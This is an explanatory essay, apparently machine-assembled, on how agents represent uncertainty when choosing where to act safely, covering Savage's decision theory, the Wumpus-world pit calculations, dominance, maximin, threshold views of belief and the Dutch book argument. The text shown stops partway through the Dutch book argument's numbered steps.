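# Probabilistic and non-probabilistic representations of uncertainty in choosing where to act safely

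## What does an agent need to know to choose a safe place to act?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, robot or computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. Many of these choices are between places. A drone looking for somewhere to land and a walker on a snow-covered glacier must both commit to a spot before they know whether it will hold them, and they may not get a second try if it doesn't.

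An agent choosing where to act can represent its uncertainty in several ways. The most familiar is to assign a probability to each possibility. It can also keep a set of probability assignments without choosing among them, list the possibilities it has not ruled out without attaching probabilities, or hold no opinion at all. The choice matters because an agent with the same evidence can judge a step safe under one representation and unsafe under another. Statisticians, philosophers and roboticists disagree about which representation an agent needs, partly because they ask different questions about the same place.

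### States, acts and outcomes

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) uses "the world" for whatever a person is uncertain about, and defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Only one state is true, and the person does not know which. An act is an option open to the person. Formally, Savage treated it as a function that assigns an outcome, which he called a "consequence", to every state.

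In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

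An act is provably safe when it is safe in every state that the agent's information leaves open. If the aim is to protect the five good eggs, breaking the sixth egg into the saucer or throwing it in the bin is provably safe, but breaking it into the bowl is not. The cook can work this out without knowing how likely the egg is to be bad. Using the saucer also lets the cook see whether the egg is good, though it adds some washing up.

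A cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet of six, and so might seem unable to fill in a table that gives one outcome for each act in each state. Savage replied that the states can be split further. Two conditions of the egg and two answers to whether a rotten egg spoils the omelet make four states, and the cook's ignorance about what an act does becomes ignorance about which state is true. Deciding how much to include in the states is harder. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's entire life as a single decision. He recommended small worlds tailored to the problem, but admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing them. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which an agent may use a small world if it has good reason to believe that the full description would lead to the same choice. This test is demanding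 for safety because a danger that the designer left out of the states cannot lower the score of any act, so an agent whose world is too small may find no sign of the danger in its calculation.

The last ingredient is utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. In Thoma's example, a year of living on a boat is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. Given a probability for each state as well, the agent can work out an act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state and adding up the results:

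EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, its expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than that of staying at home. Below about 44%, staying at home is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximizing expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and counts imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among the major challenges to it. An agent can specify the states, acts and utilities before it has any probabilities, and sometimes, as with the saucer, these are enough to identify the safe acts.

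### Missing knowledge and real chance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from facts the agent does not know, while aleatory uncertainty comes from real random variation, as with a die that has not been thrown yet. Chiarandini's lecture *Uncertainty*, based on slides by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, lists ignorance of relevant facts and "inherent stochasticity" separately among the things a probability may summarize, along with laziness, meaning the failure to write out all the exceptions. Blair (2018), in *Uncertainty*, makes a similar distinction between the dice rolls of backgammon and uncertainty from hidden features and noisy sensors.

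The distinction affects what the agent can do next. It can reduce epistemic uncertainty by looking, if looking is possible and doesn't take too much effort. But looking can't reveal the result of a die that hasn't been thrown yet, so the agent can only decide how much to risk on it. Which kind of uncertainty the agent faces also depends on how the world is modeled. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* notes that when an agent sees only part of its world, one can redescribe a random system as a deterministic one whose results depend on some unobserved feature. For example, once a die has landed under a cup, its result is fixed, and the only uncertainty left comes from not having seen it.

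In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where one cannot. In the same year John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of evidence behind it. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, retells Keynes's example of drawing a ball from an urn. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half whether the urn is known to be half white or its mixture is unknown, but more evidence supports that figure when the mixture is known.

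Later writers have drawn finer distinctions between these terms, though not always the same ones. Thoma describes a scheme in which "risk" means that the objective probabilities are known, "uncertainty" means that the agent can at least judge the probabilities for itself, "ambiguity" means that it can judge them for only some states, and "ignorance" means that it cannot judge them for any. She uses "uncertainty" more broadly, for any case in which an agent is not certain of the state or the outcome, and this broader sense is more convenient.

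### Five conditions an agent can be in

Before asking how confident an agent is that a place is safe, we need to ask whether it has any attitude to that proposition at all. An agent can lack one in more than one way.

An agent may never have considered whether a place is safe, or it may have recorded the question without an answer. The second case is a null belief, which has neither a verdict nor a degree of confidence. Zerner (2025), in *Beliefs and JavaScript types*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows this distinction from JavaScript, using "undefined" for something never noticed and "null" for something noticed but empty. For example, a robot's map might have no cell for the ground behind a wall, or it might have an empty one. The robot can search its map for empty cells and point a sensor at those places, but the search won't find ground that has no cell.

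Zerner is not sure that people ever have null beliefs. A friend once sent him a photograph of a man in the street and said it was the actor Jack Black. Asked to bet, Zerner could not settle on a probability, since neither 1 in 10,000 nor 20% felt crazy. Yet he suspects that the brain always holds some expectation, even when it is hard to state. There is little doubt that a program can have a null belief, since a slot in memory can be empty. Zerner also thinks null beliefs can be useful, because people who put a value on a belief early tend to stick to it.

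Suspended judgment is a third condition, in which the agent has considered the question and taken neither side. Philosophers distinguish this from merely lacking a belief. Jane Friedman's *Why Suspend Judging?* cites Ralph Wedgwood's remark that "even rocks and numbers" are in a state of non-belief, and a rock has not suspended judgment about anything. Friedman thinks suspension can't be defined as non-belief plus having thought about the matter, because the thinking may be brief and incomplete and may have nothing to do with why the belief is missing. Suppose a robot begins to examine a ledge, runs low on battery and never goes back. It has considered the ledge and has no belief about it, but it hasn't reached a position either, and its record is still null. For Friedman, suspension is a lasting state of mind. Her paper *Suspended Judgment* notes that one suspends judgment about *whether*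 a place is safe, never *that* it is safe, which suggests that the attitude may be directed at a question.

An agent that believes outright that a place is safe treats this as true in its reasoning, without assigning it a number, and will plan a route across it. An agent with a degree of belief, or credence, has a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident it is. Hill states the usual Bayesian thesis that a rational agent's beliefs can be represented by a single number for every proposition, and that these numbers obey the laws of probability. This thesis leaves no separate place for the blank or the suspended verdict. Whether suspension could just be a credence of one half is disputed.

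Many formal languages make fewer distinctions than these. A table in Onder's *Quantifying Uncertainty* shows that a proposition is true, false or unknown in ordinary logic, and has a degree of belief in probability theory. "Unknown" then covers a place nobody thought of, a place with an empty record and a place the agent examined without result. An agent that stores only that word cannot tell where another look might help. If its planner then treats "unknown" as "no danger found", the agent will walk onto ground about which it has no evidence.

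### A cave with hidden pits

A small example from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has all of these elements. In the Wumpus world, an agent searches for gold in a cave laid out as a four-by-four grid of squares. It starts in [1,1], with the column given first and the row second. Some squares contain pits, and one contains a monster, the wumpus. Entering a square with a pit or the wumpus kills the agent. The agent cannot see into a square from outside, but it feels a breeze in any square that shares a side with a pit and notices a smell next to the wumpus. Chiarandini gives the payoffs as +1000 for the gold, −1000 for death and −1 for each step. In Molloy's *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2019), each square other than [1,1] contains a pit with probability 0.2.

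The agent felt no breeze in [1,1], so neither neighbouring square, [1,2] or [2,1], had a pit. It visited both and felt a breeze in each. Suppose it has smelled nothing, which rules the wumpus out of every square within reach. Since [1,1] is clear, the breeze in [1,2] must come from a pit in [1,3] or [2,2], and the breeze in [2,1] must come from a pit in [2,2] or [3,1]. A single pit in [2,2] would explain both breezes.

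The pits do not move, so the agent's uncertainty is now entirely epistemic, even though the 0.2 describes the chance process that placed them. More observations would resolve it, but the agent has already visited every square it knows to be free of pits. Unlike the cook, who had a saucer, it can't learn more without stepping onto a square that might contain a pit.

Each of the three squares either has a pit or doesn't, so there are eight possible arrangements. The breezes rule out three of them, leaving five: the excluded arrangements are no pits, a pit in [1,3] only, and a pit in [3,1] only. If every square has the same prior probability p of containing a pit, independently of the others, the weight of each remaining arrangement is the product of p for each pit and 1 − p for each clear square.

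| Arrangement | [1,3] | [2,2] | [3,1] | Weight | Weight at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pit | pit | pit | p³ | 0.008 |
| B | pit | pit | clear | p²(1 − p) | 0.032 |
| C | clear | pit | pit | p²(1 − p) | 0.032 |
| D | pit | clear | pit | p²(1 − p) | 0.032 |
| E | clear | pit | clear | p(1 − p)² | 0.128 |

Each row leaves out the other ten squares of the cave, so it stands for 1,024 complete caves, one for every way of placing pits in those squares. This is an example of Savage's small world. The simplification is exact here because none of the ten squares touches [1,2] or [2,1]. Their contents therefore do not affect the breezes, and the probabilities of the 1,024 arrangements add up to 1 within each row. Michigan Technological University's *The Wumpus World* derives this line by line, giving a reason for each step.

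The weights do not yet add up to 1, because the breezes have removed three arrangements. Their total is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 + p − p²).

The probability of a pit in [1,3] is the share of this total that belongs to the arrangements with a pit there, which are A, B and D. Their weights come to

p³ + 2p²(1 − p) = p²(2 − p),

and dividing by the total gives

P(pit in [1,3]) = p(2 − p) / (1 + p − p²).

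The cave is symmetrical, so [3,1] has the same probability. For [2,2] the arrangements are A, B, C and E, with weights

p³ + 2p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p[p + (1 − p)]² = p,

so that

P(pit in [2,2]) = 1 / (1 + p − p²).

At p = 0.2 the denominator is 1.16, so the first formula gives 0.36/1.16, or 0.31, and the second gives 1/1.16, or 0.86. Both results agree with the textbook's figures, which Chiarandini and Onder reproduce. Michigan Technological University's *Details of the wumpus world calculations* calculates the first result slightly differently, using sums of 0.072 for the arrangements with a pit in [1,3] and 0.16 for those without, both of which are in the table above.

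Before the breezes, all three squares had a probability of 0.2. The evidence has raised [1,3] and [3,1] a little and [2,2] enormously. The reason is that any arrangement without a pit in [2,2] needs two pits to account for the two breezes, and when pits are rare, two are much less likely than one. Other values of p show the effect growing and shrinking:

| Prior p | Pit in [1,3] or [3,1] (each) | Pit in [2,2] |
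|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

If each square has a pit with probability p = 0.5, the five arrangements are equally likely, and the probabilities are 3/5 and 4/5. An agent that counts the remaining arrangements and treats them as equally likely gets the same numbers, even if it doesn't know p. All the figures also assume that pits are placed independently, so the formulas would not hold if pits tended to occur in clusters.

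None of the three squares the agent can reach is provably safe, because each has a pit in at least three of the five arrangements. The agent can establish this without using probabilities.

Of the unproven squares, [1,3] and [3,1] are each safer than [2,2] for any pit probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Each is p(2 − p) times as likely as [2,2] to contain a pit, and p(2 − p) equals 1 − (1 − p)², which is less than 1. The agent needs to assume that pits are independent and equally likely in every square, but it does not need to know how likely they are.

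Whether the safest square is worth the risk depends on p and the payoffs. Suppose giving up is worth 0 and we ignore the small penalty for each step. At p = 0.2, moving to [1,3] has positive expected utility only if surviving the move is worth more than 450 points to the agent, which is conceivable because there is gold worth 1,000 points somewhere in the cave. At p = 0.5, survival would have to be worth more than 1,500 points, which is more than the gold is worth.

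## When can an agent act safely without degrees of belief?

The agent in the cave listed the possible arrangements of pits, without assigning them probabilities, and found that none of its three squares was provably safe. Such a list is enough to make a decision when one act is at least as good as the others in every possible state. Otherwise, several acts remain, and an agent without probabilities needs another way to choose between them.

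### Verdicts that hold under any probabilities

One act dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every open state and better in at least one. If Savage's cook doesn't mind washing a saucer, breaking the sixth egg into the saucer dominates both breaking it into the bowl and throwing it away. If the egg is good, using the saucer is as good as using the bowl and better than throwing the egg away. If the egg is rotten, using the saucer is better than using the bowl and as good as throwing the egg away. The cook can therefore choose the saucer without considering how likely the egg is to be rotten.

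The formula for expected utility shows why. The difference between two acts, a and b, is

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ p(state) × [u(outcome of a) − u(outcome of b)].

If a dominates b, none of the differences in brackets is negative. Probabilities are never negative either, so the sum can't be negative, whatever the probabilities are. The cook also doesn't need exact utilities, only a judgment of which outcome is better in each state.

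Dominance justifies a choice only if the choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. Suppose a walker must cross a snow bridge with a heavy pack or a light one, and lists two states: the bridge holds, or it collapses. The heavy pack contains more food, which is better in both states, since rescue may take days after a collapse. The heavy pack therefore seems to dominate, but its weight makes a collapse more likely. The walker has chosen the wrong states. If the states instead describe how much weight the bridge can bear, there will be one in which it carries the light pack but not the heavy one, so the heavy pack no longer dominates.

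A provably safe act is safe whatever probabilities the agent assigns. It is safe in every open state, and the probabilities of those states add up to 1, so it is safe with probability 1. But it may not be the best act. For example, an agent that stays in [1,1] forever is provably safe but will never find the gold.

None of the acts open to the agent in the cave dominates all the others, as the five arrangements show.

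| Act | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter [1,3] | dies | dies | survives | dies | survives |
| Enter [2,2] | dies | dies | dies | survives | dies |
| Enter [3,1] | dies | survives | dies | dies | survives |
| Leave the cave | survives, no gold | survives, no gold | survives, no gold | survives, no gold | survives, no gold |

Even [1,3] does not dominate [2,2], although it is safer for every value of p. The exception is arrangement D, where an agent sure of the arrangement would be right to enter [2,2]. The earlier ranking depended on assuming that pits are independent and equally likely in every square.

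The agent can also reach the same ranking by comparing likelihoods without assigning numbers to them. Entering [1,3] is safe in C and E, while entering [2,2] is safe only in D. If C is at least as likely as D, and E is possible, then [1,3] must be the safer square. C and D each have two pits and one clear square, so an agent with no reason to think a pit is more likely in one square than another may well judge C and D equally likely.

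### The best worst case

An agent that cares only about how badly things could go can use maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best. In the cave, the worst outcome of entering any of the three squares is death and the worst outcome of leaving is going home without the gold, so a maximin agent leaves. It has to rank the outcomes but doesn't need to know how likely they are.

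An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, so it can't be lower than the utility of the worst one. The maximin act, whose worst outcome is at least as good as that of any other act, therefore has the highest expected utility that an agent can guarantee when it knows nothing about the probabilities. But it may not have the highest expected utility under the actual probabilities. In Thoma's example of the boat, the maximin act is to stay at home, which is worth 100 for certain, because living on the boat is worth only 20 if it is unseaworthy. This is still the maximin act if the boat is 99% likely to be seaworthy, even though living on a seaworthy boat is worth 200 and the expected utility of living on this one is then 198.2.

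Maximin also can't guide an agent that has to enter one of the three squares, since they all have the same worst outcome. And adding a far-fetched state to the list can completely change which action it recommends. If the roof might fall in on the agent's way out, leaving has a fatal worst case too, so maximin ranks it equal to walking into [2,2]. For the rule to be useful, someone has to decide which possibilities to leave out, which is why some methods apply it only to a set of likely outcomes.

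### What to do about "unknown"

An agent without degrees of belief needs a default rule for places that it can prove neither safe nor unsafe, because classifying a place as "unknown" doesn't determine what to do about it. A robot could avoid the unobserved parts of its map, drive across them, or go and look at them. Similarly, a climber who suspends judgment about whether a ledge is safe must still either step on it or not.

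The Hybrid-Wumpus-Agent, a program in Russell and Norvig's textbook, changes its default when it runs out of safe squares. It stores what it knows as logical sentences and checks which further sentences it can prove from them. *Logical Agent Wrapup*, a page of notes on such agents, defines a square as OK at a given time if it has no pit and no live wumpus. For a square such as [1,3], the program can't prove that it is OK, and it can't prove that it is not OK. It uses these two failures at different stages of its plan:

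1. If the agent sees the glitter of gold, it picks up the gold, returns to [1,1] over squares it has proved safe, and climbs out.
2. Otherwise it goes to an unvisited square that it has proved safe.
3. If there is no such square and it still has its arrow, it tries to shoot the wumpus.
4. If it can't plan a shot, it goes to an unvisited square that it has not proved unsafe.
5. If there is no such square either, it returns to [1,1] and leaves.

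The agent treats unknown squares as forbidden in step 2 and as allowed in step 4. A comment in the program describes the risk in step 4 as unavoidable, but the agent could have left the cave instead, as it does in step 5.

In our example, the wumpus could still be in any of the ten squares further off, so the agent may first waste its arrow on one of them, which tells it nothing about the pits. It then reaches step 4, where all three squares qualify. Russell and Norvig remark that a logical agent in this position might have to choose randomly. The risk of a random choice is the average of the three pit probabilities:

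[2p(2 − p) + 1] / [3(1 + p − p²)].

The next table compares this with choosing [1,3] and shows how many points survival must be worth for each gamble to beat leaving with nothing.

| Choice | Risk of death at p = 0.2 | Survival must be worth | Risk of death at p = 0.01 | Survival must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter [1,3] | 31% | 450 | 2% | 20 |
| Pick a square at random | 49% | 977 | 34% | 523 |
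| Leave the cave | 0% | – | 0% | – |

At p = 0.2, picking at random is about 1.6 times as dangerous as entering [1,3]. At p = 0.01, it is about 17 times as dangerous. At that lower value, [2,2] almost certainly contains a pit, and an agent that picks at random enters it one time in three.

The hybrid agent looks for the shortest route rather than picking a square at random. From [1,2], both [1,3] and [2,2] are one square away. If the agent breaks the tie with a coin toss, it dies 59% of the time at p = 0.2, which is worse than choosing at random among all three squares. If its route planner counts turns as moves, the agent may do better by luck, because it has just walked up from [1,1] and is already facing [1,3], the safer square. The danger of the squares doesn't affect the choice in either case. *Exercise 7.32* in AIMA-exercises is to show that the program is not optimal. One improvement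 would be to rank the squares by comparing C with D.

An agent that treats unknown squares as forbidden would go home. At p = 0.2, this is usually right for an agent that can't tell the squares apart, because survival would have to be worth at least 977 points to justify a random pick, and the gold is worth only 1,000 even if the agent finds it and gets out alive. An agent that can identify [1,3] as the safer square has much stronger reason to continue. At p = 0.01, going home has a large downside, because the agent gives up its chance at the gold to avoid a 2% risk.

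In *A New Approach to Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Decision Making*, Henderson, Nishida and colleagues tested agents that could rank squares by danger. The tests used ten sets of 1,000 random caves, each with a pit-free path to the gold. The agents went to the nearest of the squares with the lowest estimated danger. They succeeded in an average of 605 caves per thousand with estimates from hand-written rules, 617 with estimates from a solver that turns the game's logical rules into equations, and 625 with estimates from a large sample of caves that fitted the observations.

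Even the best of these agents failed in more than a third of the caves. If every failure was a death, it would average about 250 points per cave before subtracting points for its moves, which is better than leaving with nothing. Including the caves that the researchers excluded would lower that average. They did not test an agent without probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking helped. They also counted only successes, so their results don't distinguish an agent that left empty-handed from one that died.

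### Outright belief as a premise

Even a cautious agent takes risks, because its proof that a square is safe relies on premises, for example that pits always cause breezes and that its sensors work. *Logical Agent Wrapup* asks what would happen if the agent tripped, or if something that isn't in the rules attacked it. The difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work is called the qualification problem, and according to the notes it has no complete solution within logic. Chiarandini's lecture illustrates the problem with a plan to leave for the airport 25 minutes before a flight. The claim that this plan will get the traveler there on time may be false, and adding the conditions that there is no accident on the bridge, it doesn't rain and the tires stay intact makes the claim safer to assert but too weak to help anyone decide when to leave.

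People take some things for granted when they make decisions, and Wedgwood argues in *Outright Belief* that they have to, even when they use probabilities. Suppose someone is choosing between a bus and a train from London to Oxford, and considers two states, light traffic and heavy traffic. To calculate the expected value of taking the bus, they must treat it as certain that one of these states will occur. But the bus might crash, or terrorists might hijack it, and nobody could list every such possibility. Adding a state called "something else" doesn't help, because it doesn't specify how long the journey would take. Wedgwood concludes that any finite agent must treat as certain some things that are less justified than elementary logic. He sets aside Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which doesn't require such detailed states.

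If agents must take some things for granted, perhaps they can take more for granted and do without probabilities. The philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder treat a belief as a default premise. A walker who believes that a bridge will hold compares routes as if it will hold, without weighing the chance of a collapse, unless something about the situation overrides the default. This saves effort because, as Huang (2022) notes in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, an agent that relies on degrees of belief must track many possibilities and their probabilities, while one with outright beliefs can discard whatever it doesn't believe.

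Insurance is a difficult case for this view. Suppose a company offers to insure your car against theft for five years for ten dollars. You live in a safe area and believe that nobody will steal the car, although thefts have occasionally happened nearby. It seems rational to keep this belief and still buy the insurance. If the car is worth $10,000, the insurance is worth its price if the chance of theft is above 1 in 1,000.

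Your belief that nobody will steal your car seems to support the opposite choice. There are two states, theft and no theft, and neither buying nor declining insurance is better in both. But if you treat that belief as a premise, you remove the theft state. In the remaining state, you are ten dollars better off without insurance, so declining dominates. Dominance is a reliable rule, but it leads to a bad choice here because the belief has removed the only state in which insurance is useful.

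Ross and Schroeder can reply that the default of taking a belief for granted can be overridden. If ten dollars buys insurance against a possible $10,000 loss, you have a good reason to stop taking it for granted that the car is safe. This explains how you can believe that the car is safe and still insure it. But once you set the belief aside, you need another way to judge whether ten dollars is a good price. Credences could provide one, and Ross and Schroeder accept that people have them as well as beliefs. You also need some sense of the stakes and of how secure the belief is to notice when to override the default.

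On Wedgwood's account, each person has two sets of credences. Theoretical credences reflect how well the evidence supports a proposition, while practical credences guide decisions and may differ from one decision to another. To believe something outright is to be stably disposed to give it a practical credence of 1 for all normal purposes. Wedgwood believes outright that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Yet he would turn down a bet that paid him a dollar if he was right and had him tortured to death if he was wrong, because his practical credence would fall below 1 for such an unusual decision.

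Wedgwood's account works less well for insurance, which is a common purchase. If choosing a policy counts as a normal purpose, someone who buys theft insurance doesn't believe that the car is safe. If it doesn't count, normal purposes seem to exclude many everyday decisions about danger. An owner who allows for theft is also using a practical credence below 1, so the account reintroduces degrees of belief in the decisions where being wrong would matter most.

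Other philosophers try to avoid credences by adding attitudes that are stronger or weaker than belief, such as suspecting, being sure and being absolutely certain. Each of these is correct if the proposition is true and incorrect if it is false, whereas a credence of 0.7 is neither. The stronger attitudes require better evidence because they allow fewer ways of being wrong. You may believe, but not be sure, that nobody will steal your car. If declining theft insurance requires being sure, you should buy it.

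This gives the right answer, but if we gradually change the price of the insurance or the strength of the evidence, at some point the right decision will change too. To follow every such change, a person would need an attitude for each strength of evidence, with another between any two. One could then label these attitudes with numbers from 0 to 1 and calculate expected utilities as usual. Unlike credences, the attitudes would still be true or false, but they would no longer be a simpler guide to action. A short list of attitudes is simpler and may be good enough where the stakes come in a few rough sizes, but it will sometimes group together cases that call for different decisions.

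### Acting only on what one knows

A belief can be false or badly supported, so some philosophers hold that people should act only on what they know. This higher standard, called the knowledge norm of action, suits many decisions about safety. For example, someone who crosses a frozen lake without knowing whether the ice is thick enough has done something wrong, even if the ice holds.

People often have to act without knowing the relevant facts, which is a difficulty for the knowledge norm of action. It can be sensible to take an umbrella, for example, without knowing that it will rain. *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity* (Rich, 2021) describes several replies. Jonathan Weisberg suggests that credences can be connected to beliefs about chances, and that these beliefs may amount to knowledge. Sarah Moss thinks that a credence can itself be knowledge, so a person might know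 that rain is between 70% and 80% likely. Alexander Jackson restricts the norm to full belief, so it doesn't apply to the umbrella case.

Andy Mueller and Jacob Ross devised a case to show that such replies fail. Elvis is worried that rain will ruin his shoes. If he buys an umbrella, he loses 20 units of utility whether it rains or not. If he does nothing, he loses 50.01 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The two options are equally good if the chance of rain is 20/50.01, or about 0.39992. His credence in rain is 0.4, which matches his evidence, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 20.004 and he should buy the umbrella. But he can't know that the chance of rain is above 0.39992. His judgment isn't that precise, and he could easily have had the same credence if his evidence had supported 0.39. Mueller and Ross conclude that he acts properly on something he doesn't know.

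Rich thinks the two halves of this argument fit different versions of the story. If Elvis has read a precise forecast on a reliable website, it makes sense for him to maximize expected utility, but then he may well know the chance of rain. If he has only glanced at the clouds, he doesn't know the chance, but then he has little reason to rely on a calculation that depends on the fifth decimal place. Perhaps he knows only that the chance is between 0.35 and 0.45. Doing nothing would then have an expected loss between 17.5 and 22.5, and he would need a rule for choosing when the probabilities are imprecise. This is a good defense of the norm, though his choice then depends largely on that rule. If Elvis cares only about the worst case, he can ignore probability and buy the umbrella, since losing 20 is better than losing 50.01.

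Similarly, if an agent in the cave is told only that pits are independent and equally likely in every square, it can't know the chance of a pit in [1,3], but it can know that [1,3] is safer than [2,2]. That is enough to choose between them if it has to enter one.

### How small risks add up

An agent that relies on beliefs also has to decide when to form them. According to the threshold view, an agent believes something outright if its credence in it is high enough, say at least 95%. The agent can then use its credence once, to form the belief, and plan with the belief alone.

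Suppose a route has twenty steps, each of them 98% safe. If the agent's threshold for belief is 95%, it believes of each step that it is safe, which seems to imply that the whole route is safe. But if the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all twenty steps is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. On a route of thirty-five such steps, the agent would be more likely to die than to survive, even though it would still believe of each step that it was safe.

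If each of twenty steps on a route carries a 2% risk, the agent's chance of surviving the route depends on how those risks are related. If a single hidden cause, such as a warm spell, would make every step unsafe at once, the agent survives 98% of the time. If at most one step can be unsafe, the risks add up and the agent survives 60% of the time. For example, suppose a walker knows that exactly one of fifty snow bridges is rotten, but not which one. Each bridge is 98% likely to be sound, but a walker who crosses twenty of them has a 40% chance of crossing the rotten one.

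If the walker has to cross all fifty bridges, the walker's beliefs contradict one another, because the walker believes of each bridge that it is sound but also knows that one isn't. This is the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose. On a threshold view, one should believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. As Huang explains, any threshold below 1 leads to this problem if the lottery is large enough, and keeping such a threshold means accepting that a person may believe two things without believing both together.

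If each step of a route is provably safe, meaning safe in every open state, then so is the whole route, however long it is. Certainty is the only level of confidence that an agent can carry through a chain of reasoning without loss, so it is risky to treat a merely probable belief as certain. Wedgwood shows that this problem can arise with a single premise. Suppose you are 90% confident that a ledge is solid rock, and solid rock would hold your weight 99% of the time. If you take it for granted that the ledge is solid rock, you will treat it as 99% safe. The correct figure is 89.1% if only solid rock would hold you. Wedgwood's theoretical credences preserve the 10% chance that the ledge is not solid rock, but an agent that has kept only the belief has lost that information.

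One response is to raise the threshold when more is at stake. In Huang's example, she believes that the first metro in Toronto leaves at 6 a.m. On most days she would act on this without checking, but she would look it up if she had a flight to Paris at 8 a.m., even though the timetable would be no less reliable. She used computer simulations to compare versions of the threshold view in decisions under time pressure. Her simulated agents differed in whether their beliefs changed with the stakes and in whether they spread their credences over every possibility or only a few.

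No simple version did well in all conditions, and the best one depended on the difficulty of the task and the stakes. Huang concludes that a rule flexible enough to work everywhere would probably be too complicated to save much effort. Her simulations leave out many features of real decisions. One group of agents considers just four possibilities at a time, a number she borrowed from research on human memory and calls somewhat arbitrary. The simulations also use the stakes as the agent perceives them, so an agent that fails to recognize a dangerous situation will not raise its threshold.

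The right threshold depends on the length of the route as well as the stakes. To have a 98% chance of surviving twenty independent steps, the agent needs each step to be about 99.9% safe. An agent that has stored only the belief that each step is safe cannot tell whether a step meets this standard, because it records a 98% safe step and a 99.9% safe step in the same way.

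## Why might acting under uncertainty require probabilities?

An agent in the cave can use plain belief to conclude that [1,3] is safer than [2,2], but not to decide whether [1,3] is safe enough to enter. It has no belief either way about whether [1,3] has a pit, and neither entering nor leaving dominates the other. To decide, it has to weigh the risk of dying against what it would gain by surviving.

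### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose surviving the step into [1,3] is worth 500 points, because the agent could then go on looking for the gold. Death is worth −1000 and leaving is worth 0. If q is the probability of a pit in [1,3], then

EU(enter) = 500(1 − q) − 1000q = 500 − 1500q.

Suppose an agent gains 500 points if it enters a square and survives, loses 1000 if it falls into a pit, and gets 0 if it leaves. If the probability of a pit is q, the expected value of entering is 500 - 1500q, so the agent should enter only if q is below 1/3. For other payoffs, if survival gains G points and death loses L, the threshold is G/(G + L).

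The threshold depends on the payoffs, while q depends on the breezes and on p, the prior probability of a pit in each square.

| Prior p | Pit probability q in [1,3] | Expected utility of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | +239 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | +34 |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | −53 |

The right choice changes at q = 1/3. Substituting the earlier formula for q gives 2p² − 5p + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is p = (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.22. An agent that believes only that pits are uncommon can't tell whether p is above or below this value. A rough probability may be enough, though. If the agent knows that p is at most 0.1, it should enter, and it doesn't need to know whether p is 0.1 or 0.03.

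MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, gives an example in which the evidence stays the same and only the stakes change. Sam believes that he can reach his lunch by walking across a narrow board, and he is 99% confident that he won't fall. Lunch is worth 1 and going without it is worth −1. If the board spans a shallow ditch, falling is also worth −1, so crossing has an expected utility of 0.98 and Sam should cross. If it spans a deep chasm and falling is worth −1000, the expected utility of crossing is −9.01, and he should stay where he is. His belief that he will get across is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. He should cross the chasm only if he is more than about 99.8% confident that he won't fall.

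Sam's outright belief that a fall into the chasm would seriously hurt him is not enough to explain why he shouldn't cross. He could believe this and still be right to cross, for example if the board had guardrails. He also needs a belief about how likely he is to fall. MacFarlane argues that this is either a credence under another name or a thought about probability, which Sam may lack the concepts to have.

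These examples show that probabilities are useful. There are also several mathematical arguments that they are unavoidable, because any agent whose choices are consistent with each other will choose as if it had probabilities.

### Betting on a pit

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected degrees of belief with betting. On their approach, an agent with a credence of 0.4 that [1,3] has a pit regards 40 cents as a fair price for buying or selling a slip of paper that pays $1 if there is one.

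Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.7 that [1,3] is clear. A bookmaker sells it both slips, for 40 cents and 70 cents. Exactly one slip will pay out, so the agent pays $1.10 to receive $1 and loses 10 cents whether or not there is a pit. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is a Dutch book. If the agent's credences were 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the bookmaker would buy both slips from it for 90 cents and collect $1. The agent avoids both losses only if its two prices add up to exactly $1.

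The full argument has five steps:

1. An agent with credence q in a proposition is willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true.
2. If the agent is willing to take each of several bets, it is willing to take them all together.
3. If the agent's prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss.
4. If its prices obey the laws, no such set exists.
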